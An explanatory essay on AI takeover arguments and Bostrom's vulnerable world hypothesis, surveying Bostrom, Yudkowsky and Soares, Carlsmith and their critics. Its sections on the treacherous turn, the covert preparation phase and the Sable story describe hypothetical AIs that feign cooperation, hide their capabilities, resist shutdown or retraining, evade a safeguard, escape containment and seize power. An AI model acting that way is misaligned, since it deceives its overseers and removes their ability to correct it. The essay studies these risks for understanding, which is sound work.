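# AI takeover and the vulnerable world hypothesis

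## What AI takeover and a vulnerable world mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future and humans cannot take it back. The vulnerable world hypothesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In this condition, states have only limited means of stopping dangerous individuals and of holding one another to agreements.

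AI takeover and the vulnerable world hypothesis raise different questions, though people easily confuse them because both involve bad outcomes and AI can play a part in each. The first question is whether a superintelligent AI, or people using one, could take control of the world from everyone else. The second is whether technological progress will, by default, give civilisation the means to destroy itself, whoever ends up using them. A person can consistently answer yes to either and no to the other. For example, someone who trusts AI to do what its makers want may still expect a cheap weapon to destroy civilisation, and someone who thinks society can survive any weapon may still fear an AI takeover.

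### Two questions, four cases

AI can be aligned or not, and the world can be vulnerable or not, which gives four cases. Here, "aligned" means that the AI does what its makers intended, and "vulnerable" means that some technology within reach would devastate civilisation by default.

| | World not vulnerable | World vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| AI aligned | A virus escapes from a laboratory. An AI designs a vaccine within days, and the outbreak kills thousands and then ends. | An obedient AI coaches five people through making a pathogen against which no defence exists. Billions die. |
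| AI misaligned | An AI that runs ministries, armies and power grids stops taking orders. Nobody dies and the economy keeps growing, but no one can ever remove it. | Two companies race to build superintelligence. The leader releases an AI it knows to be unsafe, because its rival would take even greater risks. The AI seizes control and billions die. |

The obedient accomplice in the top right shows most clearly why the questions differ. The case adapts a scenario Bostrom calls "moderately easy bio-doom", in which five semi-skilled people working for a year can make a biological agent that kills billions from a single point of release. He thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years once that became possible, and notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought biological and nuclear weapons. Bostrom's scenario involves no AI, but with an AI tutor, five unskilled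 people could do the same work. The AI would not need a harmful goal of its own, because its makers built it to help whoever is using it.

The classification depends on that last detail. If the makers had trained the AI to refuse such requests and the five had persuaded it to comply, its behaviour would differ from what its makers intended, and the case would belong in the bottom row. One developer's care also does not protect the world if a careless developer sells an equally capable AI.

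The bottom-left cell is odd, but a world in which an AI can seize power need not be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense. His hypothesis concerns devastation, which he defines as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of over half in world GDP that lasts more than a decade. An AI that takes power and leaves everyone alive and prosperous causes neither. Readers who object that any such world is vulnerable by definition still have a point. Bostrom uses "technology" very broadly, to include ideas and institutions as well as machines, so a misaligned superintelligence could well be a "black ball", his name for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He also mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at existential catastrophe, and a bloodless takeover might meet it.

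The bottom-right case involves both questions. Bostrom connects them in a footnote about a race to superintelligence. In bad circumstances, he writes, the leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. If it launches, the misaligned AI does the damage, but the launch happens because no authority can stop the race. Either solving alignment in time or an enforceable agreement between the racers could have prevented it.

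AI takeover and a vulnerable world need different remedies. If engineers learn to make AI do exactly what its makers want, they reduce the risk of takeover but do not make the world less vulnerable. They could make it more vulnerable, since a more obedient AI is also more useful to people who want to cause mass destruction. If governments build good defences against pathogens, they make the world less vulnerable, but a misaligned AI may still take over.

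The grid simplifies reality. An AI may behave as intended on ten thousand tasks and fail on the next, and a society may be safe from one weapon while another would destroy it.

### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including strategy and research. A system that excels only at chess or medical diagnosis does not qualify. The definition does not require consciousness, emotions or a body. It includes strategy and research because they matter most for takeover. Skill at strategy helps an agent win power, and skill at research helps it build weapons or better AI.

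A misaligned AI is one whose goals or behaviour differ from what its makers intended. A cleaning robot that earns its reward by sweeping dirt under the carpet is misaligned, even though it is neither malicious nor dangerous. The definition applies whether or not the makers' intentions are good, so an AI that faithfully helps a dictator crush his opponents is aligned with him. The question about takeover therefore has to cover people as well as machines. A general or a company director with sole command of an obedient superintelligence might have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

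An "AI takeover" happens when AI systems gain control over humanity's future and humans cannot reverse it. If an AI breaks into a company's computers and engineers shut it down the next morning, the incident is not a takeover, because people could reverse it, though it may be evidence about takeover. A takeover need not be fast or violent. AI systems could seize control by force in a week, or gain it over decades as people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take any of them back.

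An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In the second case, billions of people might still be alive and well, but they and their descendants would have lost the chance to do nearly everything they could otherwise have done. For example, Bostrom counts a complete and lasting halt to invention as an existential catastrophe, because civilisation would stagnate for good.

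Takeover and extinction can therefore each happen without the other. The AI in the bottom left of the table takes over and kills no one. The pathogen in the top right, if it killed the last survivors too, would end humanity without putting an AI in charge. Whether a takeover that spares everyone is still an existential catastrophe depends on what the AI does with its power and how much human self-government is worth. A forecaster can consistently give takeover a 20 per cent chance and extinction 5 per cent, so comparing one person's takeover estimate with another's extinction estimate can suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist. Civilisational devastation is a lower threshold than either half of existential catastrophe. Fifteen per cent of today's population is over 1.2 billion people, but the rest could conceivably rebuild.

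### Where the ideas came from

The worry about technology in general grew out of the atomic bomb. On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada conceded that there could be "no adequate military defence" against the new weapons, in a statement reproduced in Hansard (1945), the record of the British Parliament. Thirteen days later the philosopher Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords that the bomb would soon become cheaper and more destructive, and that a bomb of the existing kind might one day set off a far larger hydrogen explosion. He asked, in the debate recorded in Hansard (1945), whether a scientific society can continue to exist or "must such a society inevitably bring itself to destruction". He thought prohibitions on paper were useless, because a country that expects war loses more by obeying one than by breaking it. He proposed that only an international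 body, strong enough to fight a great power, should hold atomic weapons.

Russell's warning already contains the outline of Bostrom's hypothesis, in which an invention ruins civilisation by default and a change in the world order is the way out. Russell saw the danger as coming from states at war, not from someone acting alone, so he thought that abolishing war would be enough. States have not abolished war, yet no one has used an atomic bomb in war since Nagasaki, which counts against the more urgent parts of his warning. Bostrom would reply that humanity was lucky, because atomic bombs turned out to be hard to make.

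Ten years after Russell's speech, *Can we survive technology?* by the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) extended the worry from the bomb to technology in general. He observed that machines had made every large operation faster but human reaction times had stayed the same, so the extra speed had gone into covering more territory rather than finishing sooner. There had been territory to spare for two centuries, but by 1955 single operations were approaching the size of the earth, and the political units meant to contain them were far too small.

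Von Neumann did not think that banning the dangerous parts of technology would help. In the fuller text that Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints, he argues that useful and harmful techniques are too close together to separate, and that military secrecy lasts perhaps five years. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, and an authority capable of that could exist only if nations had already settled their disputes. In the closing lines, which his old institute excerpts in *Of Historical Note*, he could recommend only "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

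The worry about machines has a separate history. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing warned that a machine able to think might think better than people do. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the passage, in which Turing supposes that humans might keep such machines subservient by cutting the power "at strategic moments" but says that our species should feel humbled even so. Turing's wartime colleague, the statistician I. J. Good, proposed a mechanism. He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

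In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which he expected to be the last invention that people would ever need to make. He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers often omit this condition. In 1998 Good changed his mind. In a biographical note for an award ceremony, which his assistant later gave to Barrat, he wrote that he suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Such competition had also been an obstacle for Russell and von Neumann when they looked for ways to control nuclear weapons.

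Bostrom later wrote the standard statement of each worry. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead and use it for ends that no human chose. In a review, Brundage (2015) judged the book clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. Bostrom's 2019 paper defined the older fear about invention and named it the vulnerable world hypothesis.

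### Who disagrees, and about what

There are roughly four positions on AI takeover. Some people think a superintelligence would take over by default, because power is useful for almost any goal it might have. Others think takeover is a serious possibility but far from certain. A third group worries about gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, and people lose their influence without any revolt. A fourth group expects people to keep advanced AI under control. The central position on technology in general is the vulnerable world hypothesis, whose critics reject either its account of the danger or its proposed remedies.

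Most of the quarrel comes down to six questions:

- Do AI systems seek power against their makers' wishes?
- How quickly could AI capabilities grow, and could AI that improves AI set off the explosion that Good described?
- Could a superintelligence actually overpower humanity, given that it would start out dependent on human hardware and electricity?
- Does technological progress make destruction easier faster than it makes protection easier?
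- Can a vulnerable world become safe without surveillance and central power on a scale that amounts to tyranny?
- Should governments and companies halt the building of superintelligence, slow it, deter one another from it, or try to get there first?

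## The case that superintelligence would take over by default

Some people who fear an AI takeover think it would be the normal result of building a superintelligence. "By default" here means "unless someone first works out how to control it". Bostrom gave the case its standard form between 2012 and 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, restated it for a general audience in 2025. Their versions differ, but both rest on four premises:

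1. Goals are independent of intelligence. A superintelligent AI could have almost any goal, including one that nobody would want it to have.
2. Most goals make power useful. Whatever an AI is trying to do, it can usually do more of it with more resources and less interference.
3. Training does not reliably install the intended goal.
4. A capable enough system would win if it came into conflict with humanity.

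If all four premises are true, a superintelligence would probably have a goal its makers did not intend, would have a reason to take power in pursuit of it, and would succeed. But moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance of about 41 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, they would have to be nearly 99 per cent sure of each.

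### Goals are independent of intelligence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this premise the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi for ever. Either could be brilliant at planning, engineering and persuasion, and would use those skills to pursue its goal.

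Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An AI could therefore be superintelligent and have the goal of counting sand, though many readers feel that a truly intelligent being would notice that this is pointless. It could understand morality well enough to predict what people will condemn, as a good fraudster does, and not care. Bostrom adds that even if some moral truths motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an AI might plan superbly without being able to grasp them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary, observes that his argument relies on the possibility of an AI whose final goals are stable and strong enough to override everything else. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

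This premise is hard to deny, but it is only about what is possible. It gives a reason not to trust intelligence alone to make an AI kind, but doesn't show which goals AI companies will produce. Bostrom also thought that the goal of counting grains of sand would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. That looks doubtful now that developers train AI on enormous amounts of human writing, from which it picks up human concepts before anyone gives it a task.

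### Most goals make power useful

An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible has a reason to stop people from switching it off or retraining it to pursue a different goal, because either would leave it calculating fewer digits. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and electricity, which would let it calculate more. It has these reasons even though nobody programmed it to value survival or wealth. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would want some of the same things. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

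Modest goals may not avoid the problem. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring equipment to recheck the count. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if checking had no downside for the AI, it would have no reason to stop.

Bostrom attaches several conditions. An agent with access to good advice may not need to become cleverer, and an agent among equally powerful rivals may not benefit from expanding. The argument for self-preservation also requires a goal that extends into the future, so it doesn't apply to an AI that cares only about finishing its current answer. Something can also be useful without being worth taking. Money helps with almost anyone's plans, yet most people don't rob banks, because they might get caught and because they care about other things too. Whether real AI systems seek power is a separate question, which researchers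 have studied with both theorems and experiments.

### Training does not reliably install the intended goal

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom mostly imagined programmers who give an AI a goal and then find they described it badly. An AI told to make people smile, for example, might follow the instruction literally and paralyse their faces into permanent grins.

Developers today reward good behaviour and hope that the right goal develops, rather than writing a goal into the program. Suppose that a company rewards an AI whenever human raters like its answers. The goals "tell the truth" and "tell the raters what they will believe" earn the same reward as long as the raters can spot every mistake, so the training cannot favour one over the other. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the AI knows things that the raters cannot check, which would be most of the time with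 a superintelligence.

The example shows that a reward can fit more than one goal, but not that the AI will end up with a bad one. That premise is the most disputed in the argument.

### A capable enough system would win

Bostrom thought the first superintelligence was especially likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because it could improve itself faster than its rivals could catch up. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a largely critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts this premise. It compares plans for containing a superintelligence to five-year-olds' schemes. Children are amazed when a parent works out what happened from a pool of superglue on the floor, because they don't know enough to guess which clues will give them away.

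The comparison assumes that the AI is an agent with plans of its own. *Scenario*, the research group AI Impacts' survey of arguments for takeover, notes that people don't generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at something. A calculator, for example, is far better than its owner at arithmetic but has no plans of its own.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that testing an AI while it is weak may not show whether it is safe, because it could later make a "treacherous turn". A misaligned AI that understands its situation would expect its makers to retrain it or switch it off if it misbehaved. Behaving well is therefore the best way to reach its goal, whatever that is, until it is strong enough to resist them. Bostrom had already described this in 2012, when he wrote that the pi-calculating AI would cooperate until it expected to calculate more digits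 by destroying humanity, and that its behaviour would then take a "sinister turn".

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that an AI's safety record might improve as it got smarter, because a smarter AI makes fewer mistakes and better understands what its makers hope to see. Engineers could reasonably conclude from years of experience that smarter AI is safer, and be wrong once an AI was capable enough to take over.

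The argument depends heavily on perfect deception. Suppose engineers think an AI is equally likely to be trustworthy or treacherous, and it passes twenty independent tests. If a treacherous AI would pass every time, the odds are still even. If it would slip up in one test in ten, it had only a 12 per cent chance of passing all twenty, and the odds are now about eight to one that the AI is trustworthy. AI systems will presumably become able to deceive before they become good at it, so some should get caught. But if engineers train away every slip they notice, they may be left with the systems that are best at hiding their treachery.

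### Bostrom's four phases of takeover

*Superintelligence* describes how a takeover might unfold. In the "pre-criticality" phase, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself but still depends on human programmers for most of the work. The "recursive self-improvement" phase begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than the programmers are. This sets off Good's intelligence explosion, which makes the AI far better than people at strategy, hacking, persuasion and research.

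The "covert preparation" phase is a drawn-out version of the treacherous turn. The AI makes a long-term plan and hides it, pretending to be cooperative and perhaps less able than it is. If its makers have sealed it off from the internet, it persuades a gatekeeper to let it out or hacks its way out. In the last phase, "overt implementation", it is strong enough to no longer need secrecy. It might kill people directly with weapons it has invented and secretly built, or they might die because it covers their habitat with factories.

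This scenario depends mostly on self-improvement and secrecy. One project must pull far ahead of all the others, and its staff must miss or ignore what the AI is doing. The escape, though, looks easier than Bostrom supposed. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI relays a colleague's recollection that people debated for years whether a superintelligence could get out of a sealed computer. Companies then rushed to connect their strongest systems to the internet.

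### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone makes a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*).

The argument starts from the claim that people grow modern AI rather than design it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that an AI model consists of billions of initially random numbers called weights. An automatic process adjusts each weight slightly, billions of times, in whichever direction makes good outputs more likely. Engineers understand this process but not the AI it produces, much as a gardener can raise a plant without knowing genetics. They can't look at the weights and tell how the AI will behave in a new situation or what it is trying to do.

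Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that goals grown in this way are strange. Evolution led our ancestors to seek energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar. Their descendants satisfied that taste by inventing sucralose, a sweetener that provides no energy. Nobody could have predicted sucralose from the rule "survive and reproduce". Similarly, an AI trained to win human approval might end up with a preference that approval happened to satisfy during training. With more power, it could satisfy that preference better in other ways, such as drugging people so that they express happiness, or doing something that has nothing to do with people.

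An AI like this could take over without hating anyone. Most people wish orangutans well, yet people cut down their forests because they want the land. A superintelligence would likewise want matter and energy for its own purposes, and humans would be in the way.

The last part of the case is that nobody can correct the first failure. Adler, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere. The Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed for that sort of reason, but NASA could build another. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) splits the argument into two claims. One, that the first lethal failure is final because nobody can learn from extinction, is true by definition. The other is a prediction that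 misalignment will stay hidden until humans have already lost control, so there will be no usable warning. If that prediction is wrong, developers could learn from many smaller failures before a lethal one.

### The story of Sable

The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, made by a company called Galvanic. AI in Context quotes many of the details in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and its retelling on video*. Sable has a long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in long lists of numbers instead of English. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to work on a set of math problems. A person would need about fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts as Sable does in that run.

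During the run, Sable's thinking changes so much that a safeguard that worked on earlier models fails to trigger. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, so it shapes its thoughts so that the training will strengthen the ones it wants to keep. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture, but doesn't because a proof would attract attention. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic's computers and replace a smaller model's weights with ones they chose. Sable also builds an obedient version of itself that specialises in biomedicine. Eventually it releases a virus that seems mild but causes cancers, knowing that people will turn to AI for the cures.

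Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict that events will follow this story. They compare themselves to someone who bets on the chess program Stockfish to beat a human. Predicting the moves would be a "hard call", but predicting the winner is an "easy call". They intend the story to show that a takeover needs neither a malicious programmer nor a godlike mind. Sable starts out about as clever as a human genius, and Bensinger explains that the story leaves out a runaway intelligence explosion partly to show that the danger doesn't depend on one.

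The story is weak evidence because a writer can make each step succeed. It counters the claim that no route to takeover exists, but not the claim that each route would probably fail. AI in Context's version replaces some of the more exotic technology, so Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. This shows that the plot doesn't need a breakthrough in AI design, but it also makes Sable easier to catch, since engineers could read at least some of its thinking.

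### What changed between 2014 and 2025

Bostrom typically describes an AI that pursues one clear goal its programmers specified badly, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have a jumble of drives that nobody specified. Yudkowsky once worried that an AI might share nearly all human values but lack an important one, such as freedom. In a comment that Bensinger quotes, he says the book puts little weight on this because current methods are too crude to get that close to human values. He now expects an AI to learn some values that are roughly right in the situations it was trained on, then pursue them to extremes that look nothing like what people hoped for.

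Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 version depends less on speed than Bostrom's, and they are much more confident. Bostrom called catastrophe the default outcome but spent a large part of his book on ways to avoid it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think every existing plan will fail and want a worldwide ban.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, treats the two books as one chain of reasoning from an intelligence explosion to lethal misalignment. He argues that by late 2025 nobody had observed sustained self-improvement or misalignment that could not be fixed. This objection is stronger against Bostrom's phases than against the Sable scenario. Both books are also about a machine that did not exist, so the lack of a catastrophe is only weak evidence against them, though a lasting lack of smaller warning signs would be stronger evidence.

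### Whether extinction follows from imperfect alignment

Reviewers have mostly accepted that AI training is unreliable but asked why that would be deadly. The reviewer for The Argument points out that an AI asked for two plus two gives the right answer every time, so training does work reliably for some things. Yudkowsky and Soares say that making an AI safe is a much harder kind of problem, but reading their book left the reviewer as unsure about that as before. The reviewer also says the book barely defends two assumptions: that nobody can build a superintelligence that just answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals, and that there is no point in waiting for more warning signs.

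The philosopher Will MacAskill argued that today's AI systems are "imperfectly" aligned rather than "catastrophically" misaligned. An AI with somewhat wrong goals, he said, might still dislike risk and prefer a deal with humans to a dangerous attempt at seizing power. Bensinger replied that the trouble comes from new options rather than from the imperfection itself. A more capable AI keeps finding options that its training never covered, and drives that led to good results among the old options may lead to terrible ones among the new. Even an AI that dislikes risk might try to take over, because leaving humans in charge could be the riskier choice if they might build a rival AI. An AI would also have no incentive to keep a bargain once it could win without one.

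Bensinger explains how a small flaw could become fatal, but not why it almost certainly would. He claims that safeguards will "inevitably" fail in some way that matters, which is what MacAskill doubts. Takeover also might not lead to extinction. Keeping humanity alive would take a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, so even a slight concern for people might be enough, much as people who clear forests also pay for orangutan reserves. Yudkowsky's point about extremes partly answers this, since a distorted concern for people might preserve something that no person would want to be. That would still be a catastrophe, though a different one from the catastrophe in the title.

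The other main dispute is about the period between today's AI and superintelligence. MacAskill complains that the book skips this period, though each generation of AI could help people align the next. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with the book for a similar reason in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He expects that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, researchers will be used to seeing AI do unintended things with noticeably bad results.

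Bensinger answers this with the example of a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, a coup eventually becomes possible, and tests of the general's loyalty before then may not show what he will do afterward. Bensinger also doubts that weaker AI could do the alignment research. It might be as stumped as people are, or confidently wrong, and an AI clever enough to succeed might also see that helping was against its interests.

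Collier, in *More Was Possible*, was harsher, calling the book less coherent than its authors' earlier work. Max Harms of MIRI answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the "It" in the book's title means a misaligned superintelligence able to take over the world. A weaker AI that tried and failed might teach people something useful, but by that definition it would not be "It". Critics in the same discussion said the story of Sable undermines this defence, because Sable acquires the ability and the desire to escape in a single night. If abilities arrive more gradually, one would expect to see a series of failed attempts first.

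The general's story shows that no test made before a coup is possible can exactly reproduce the situation once one is possible. But a ruler who had caught several clumsier generals plotting would know a good deal about what to look for. Nobody knows how much such lessons would carry over to a far more capable AI, so there is reason to worry about a takeover without being certain of it.

Few reviewers accept the conclusion without qualification. Lawfare's reviewer judged it unproven because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would beat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) called the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but found much less evidence in it than the title led them to expect. Even a reviewer on the forum LessWrong who otherwise agrees with the book (*Book Review*) would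 put "probably" before "dies" in the title.

Bensinger thinks a much lower probability would be alarming enough, since nobody would let their family board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. MacAskill, who puts the risk of takeover somewhere between 1 and 40 per cent, agrees that the situation is frightening. In a comment on Bensinger's reply, he says that Bensinger has misread him as relaxed about it, and that the book claims a much higher chance of ruin than 10 per cent. He also asks how MIRI's researchers can be so sure that today's safety work will not be enough when they say it is of some use.

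## The case that takeover is possible but uncertain

Many people who take the risk of an AI takeover seriously don't expect one to happen. They think a takeover would need several things to go wrong, so they try to estimate how likely each one is. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a well-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked how likely AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

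### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls "APS" (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. An APS system need not be superintelligent, meaning better than people at nearly everything.

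He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65 per cent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of the systems people use will seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
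5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The first two numbers give a 52 per cent chance that people will have both the means and a strong motive to build APS systems. Multiplying by the third lowers this to 21 per cent, and by the fourth to about 14 per cent. The fifth reduces it to 5.4 per cent and the sixth to 5.1 per cent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, without saying which premises he had revised.

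To support the third premise, Carlsmith explains why people might use an AI that will turn on them, even though nobody wants to. He imagines chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than humans. The chimps live in a laboratory and will design vaccines or military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they don't care about people and would seize power if it got them more food. He thinks someone would still give them influence in the outside world, because a government facing a pandemic would want the vaccine and a company that refused their help might lose to one that accepted it. He nevertheless gave this premise only a 40 per cent probability, partly because ordinary testing should reveal many problems and partly because an AI would need a fairly specific set of motives to fake good behaviour.

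Carlsmith also expects "warning shots", in which people catch weaker AI systems lying or breaking out of containment. These are one reason he gave the fourth premise 65 per cent rather than more. But he doesn't think they would be enough. Like Bostrom, he worries that more capable systems would get caught less often without being any safer. And some companies might carry on regardless, much as countries kept burning fossil fuels after scientists agreed it was warming the planet.

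The gap between the fourth and fifth premises is large. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, which would be terrible but far from humans losing control. After a disaster on that scale, governments might ban whole classes of AI, as countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after nuclear accidents.

Unlike Bostrom's version of the default-takeover argument, Carlsmith's doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a single dominant AI. Many AI systems with different goals could together leave people powerless. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the world.

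### Which premises matter most

The last column of the table shows how much Carlsmith's overall estimate would change if an optimist or a pessimist replaced his probability for one premise and left the other five unchanged.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Optimist | Pessimist | Overall risk if only this premise changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible | 65% | 50% | 90% | 4.0% to 7.1% |
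| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% | 4.5% to 5.8% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 20% | 75% | 2.6% to 9.6% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 45% | 85% | 3.6% to 6.7% |
| 5. Humanity loses power for good | 40% | 20% | 75% | 2.6% to 9.6% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 98% | 4.9% to 5.3% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **0.6%** | **38%** | |

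The third and fifth premises matter most because Carlsmith gave them his lowest probabilities, which leaves them the most room to rise. If he accepted the pessimist's numbers for only those two, his estimate would rise from 5 to 18 per cent. The sixth premise hardly matters unless someone thinks that a world run by AI might be a good one. Using his own low and high inputs, Carlsmith got estimates from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

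Unlike the other premises, the first two may be settled by time. Someone who became certain of both and kept the rest of Carlsmith's numbers would put the risk at about 10 per cent. That figure is also a better comparison with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence, but it is still far below their near-certainty. To get close to their view, one would have to be almost sure both that safe systems are much harder to build and that humanity could not recover from the first disasters.

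### Too many steps, or too few routes

Dividing a claim into steps can make it look less likely than it is, because people are reluctant to call anything about the future 99 per cent certain. Someone who never gives a step more than 80 per cent will give a six-step claim at most a 26 per cent chance, and the same claim divided into twelve steps at most 7 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy".

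People can also forget what the earlier premises imply. By the fifth premise, AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, so the warning shots must have failed to prompt an adequate response. Someone who pictures today's world when estimating whether humanity would recover will probably be too hopeful.

Carlsmith agrees that both mistakes are possible, but points out that asking "Will AI take over?" all at once makes it easy to overlook how many things have to go wrong, and that some events really do require many conditions. He also tried the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is only a weak check, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between the two versions and admits that he was used to thinking in terms of six premises.

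The opposite objection is that disaster could arrive by several routes, so a single chain of premises will always miss some of the risk. A laboratory might build an APS system out of curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive, or a system might escape before anyone decided to use it. Carlsmith accepts this, and says he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises. He leaves out other catastrophes, including those in which people use obedient AI to take power. If two other independent routes each had a 5 per cent chance, the total risk would be about 14 per cent.

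He has doubts in the other direction too. His story is "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He mostly discusses it with friends and colleagues who already worry about AI. His own best guess varies between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. The premises are therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than for deciding how worried to be.

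### Ways to survive

Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask instead what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They begin with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that at least one of these is false, and they describe four ways that could happen:

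- **Technical plateau:** scientists never work out how to build AI that powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** some AI systems would destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Cappelen and colleagues find a problem with each of four ways that humanity might avoid an AI takeover. The recent pace of progress and the level of investment count against a technical plateau. A ban would need every country to agree, though each would gain by continuing development. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources and the conflict that people create by trying to control AI. Oversight would have to become more reliable as AI became more powerful.

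Humanity survives if any one of the four layers of protection works, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. Each percentage in the table is the chance that a layer works if the layers to its left have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
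| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The alignment fan, for example, assigns a 90 per cent chance that science won't stop AI and an 80 per cent chance that a ban won't either, so the chance that neither stops it is 72 per cent. Alignment fails in half of those cases, or 36 per cent overall. Oversight fails in 60 per cent of the cases where alignment fails, so the chance that all four fail is 21.6 per cent.

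The pessimist and the strong optimist differ by a factor of only nine on each layer, but these differences multiply, so the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable, and conclude that the risk is at least about 5 per cent. Even someone who is 80 per cent sure that AI will never become powerful enough would put the risk above 5 per cent unless they were at least 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight would save us if it did.

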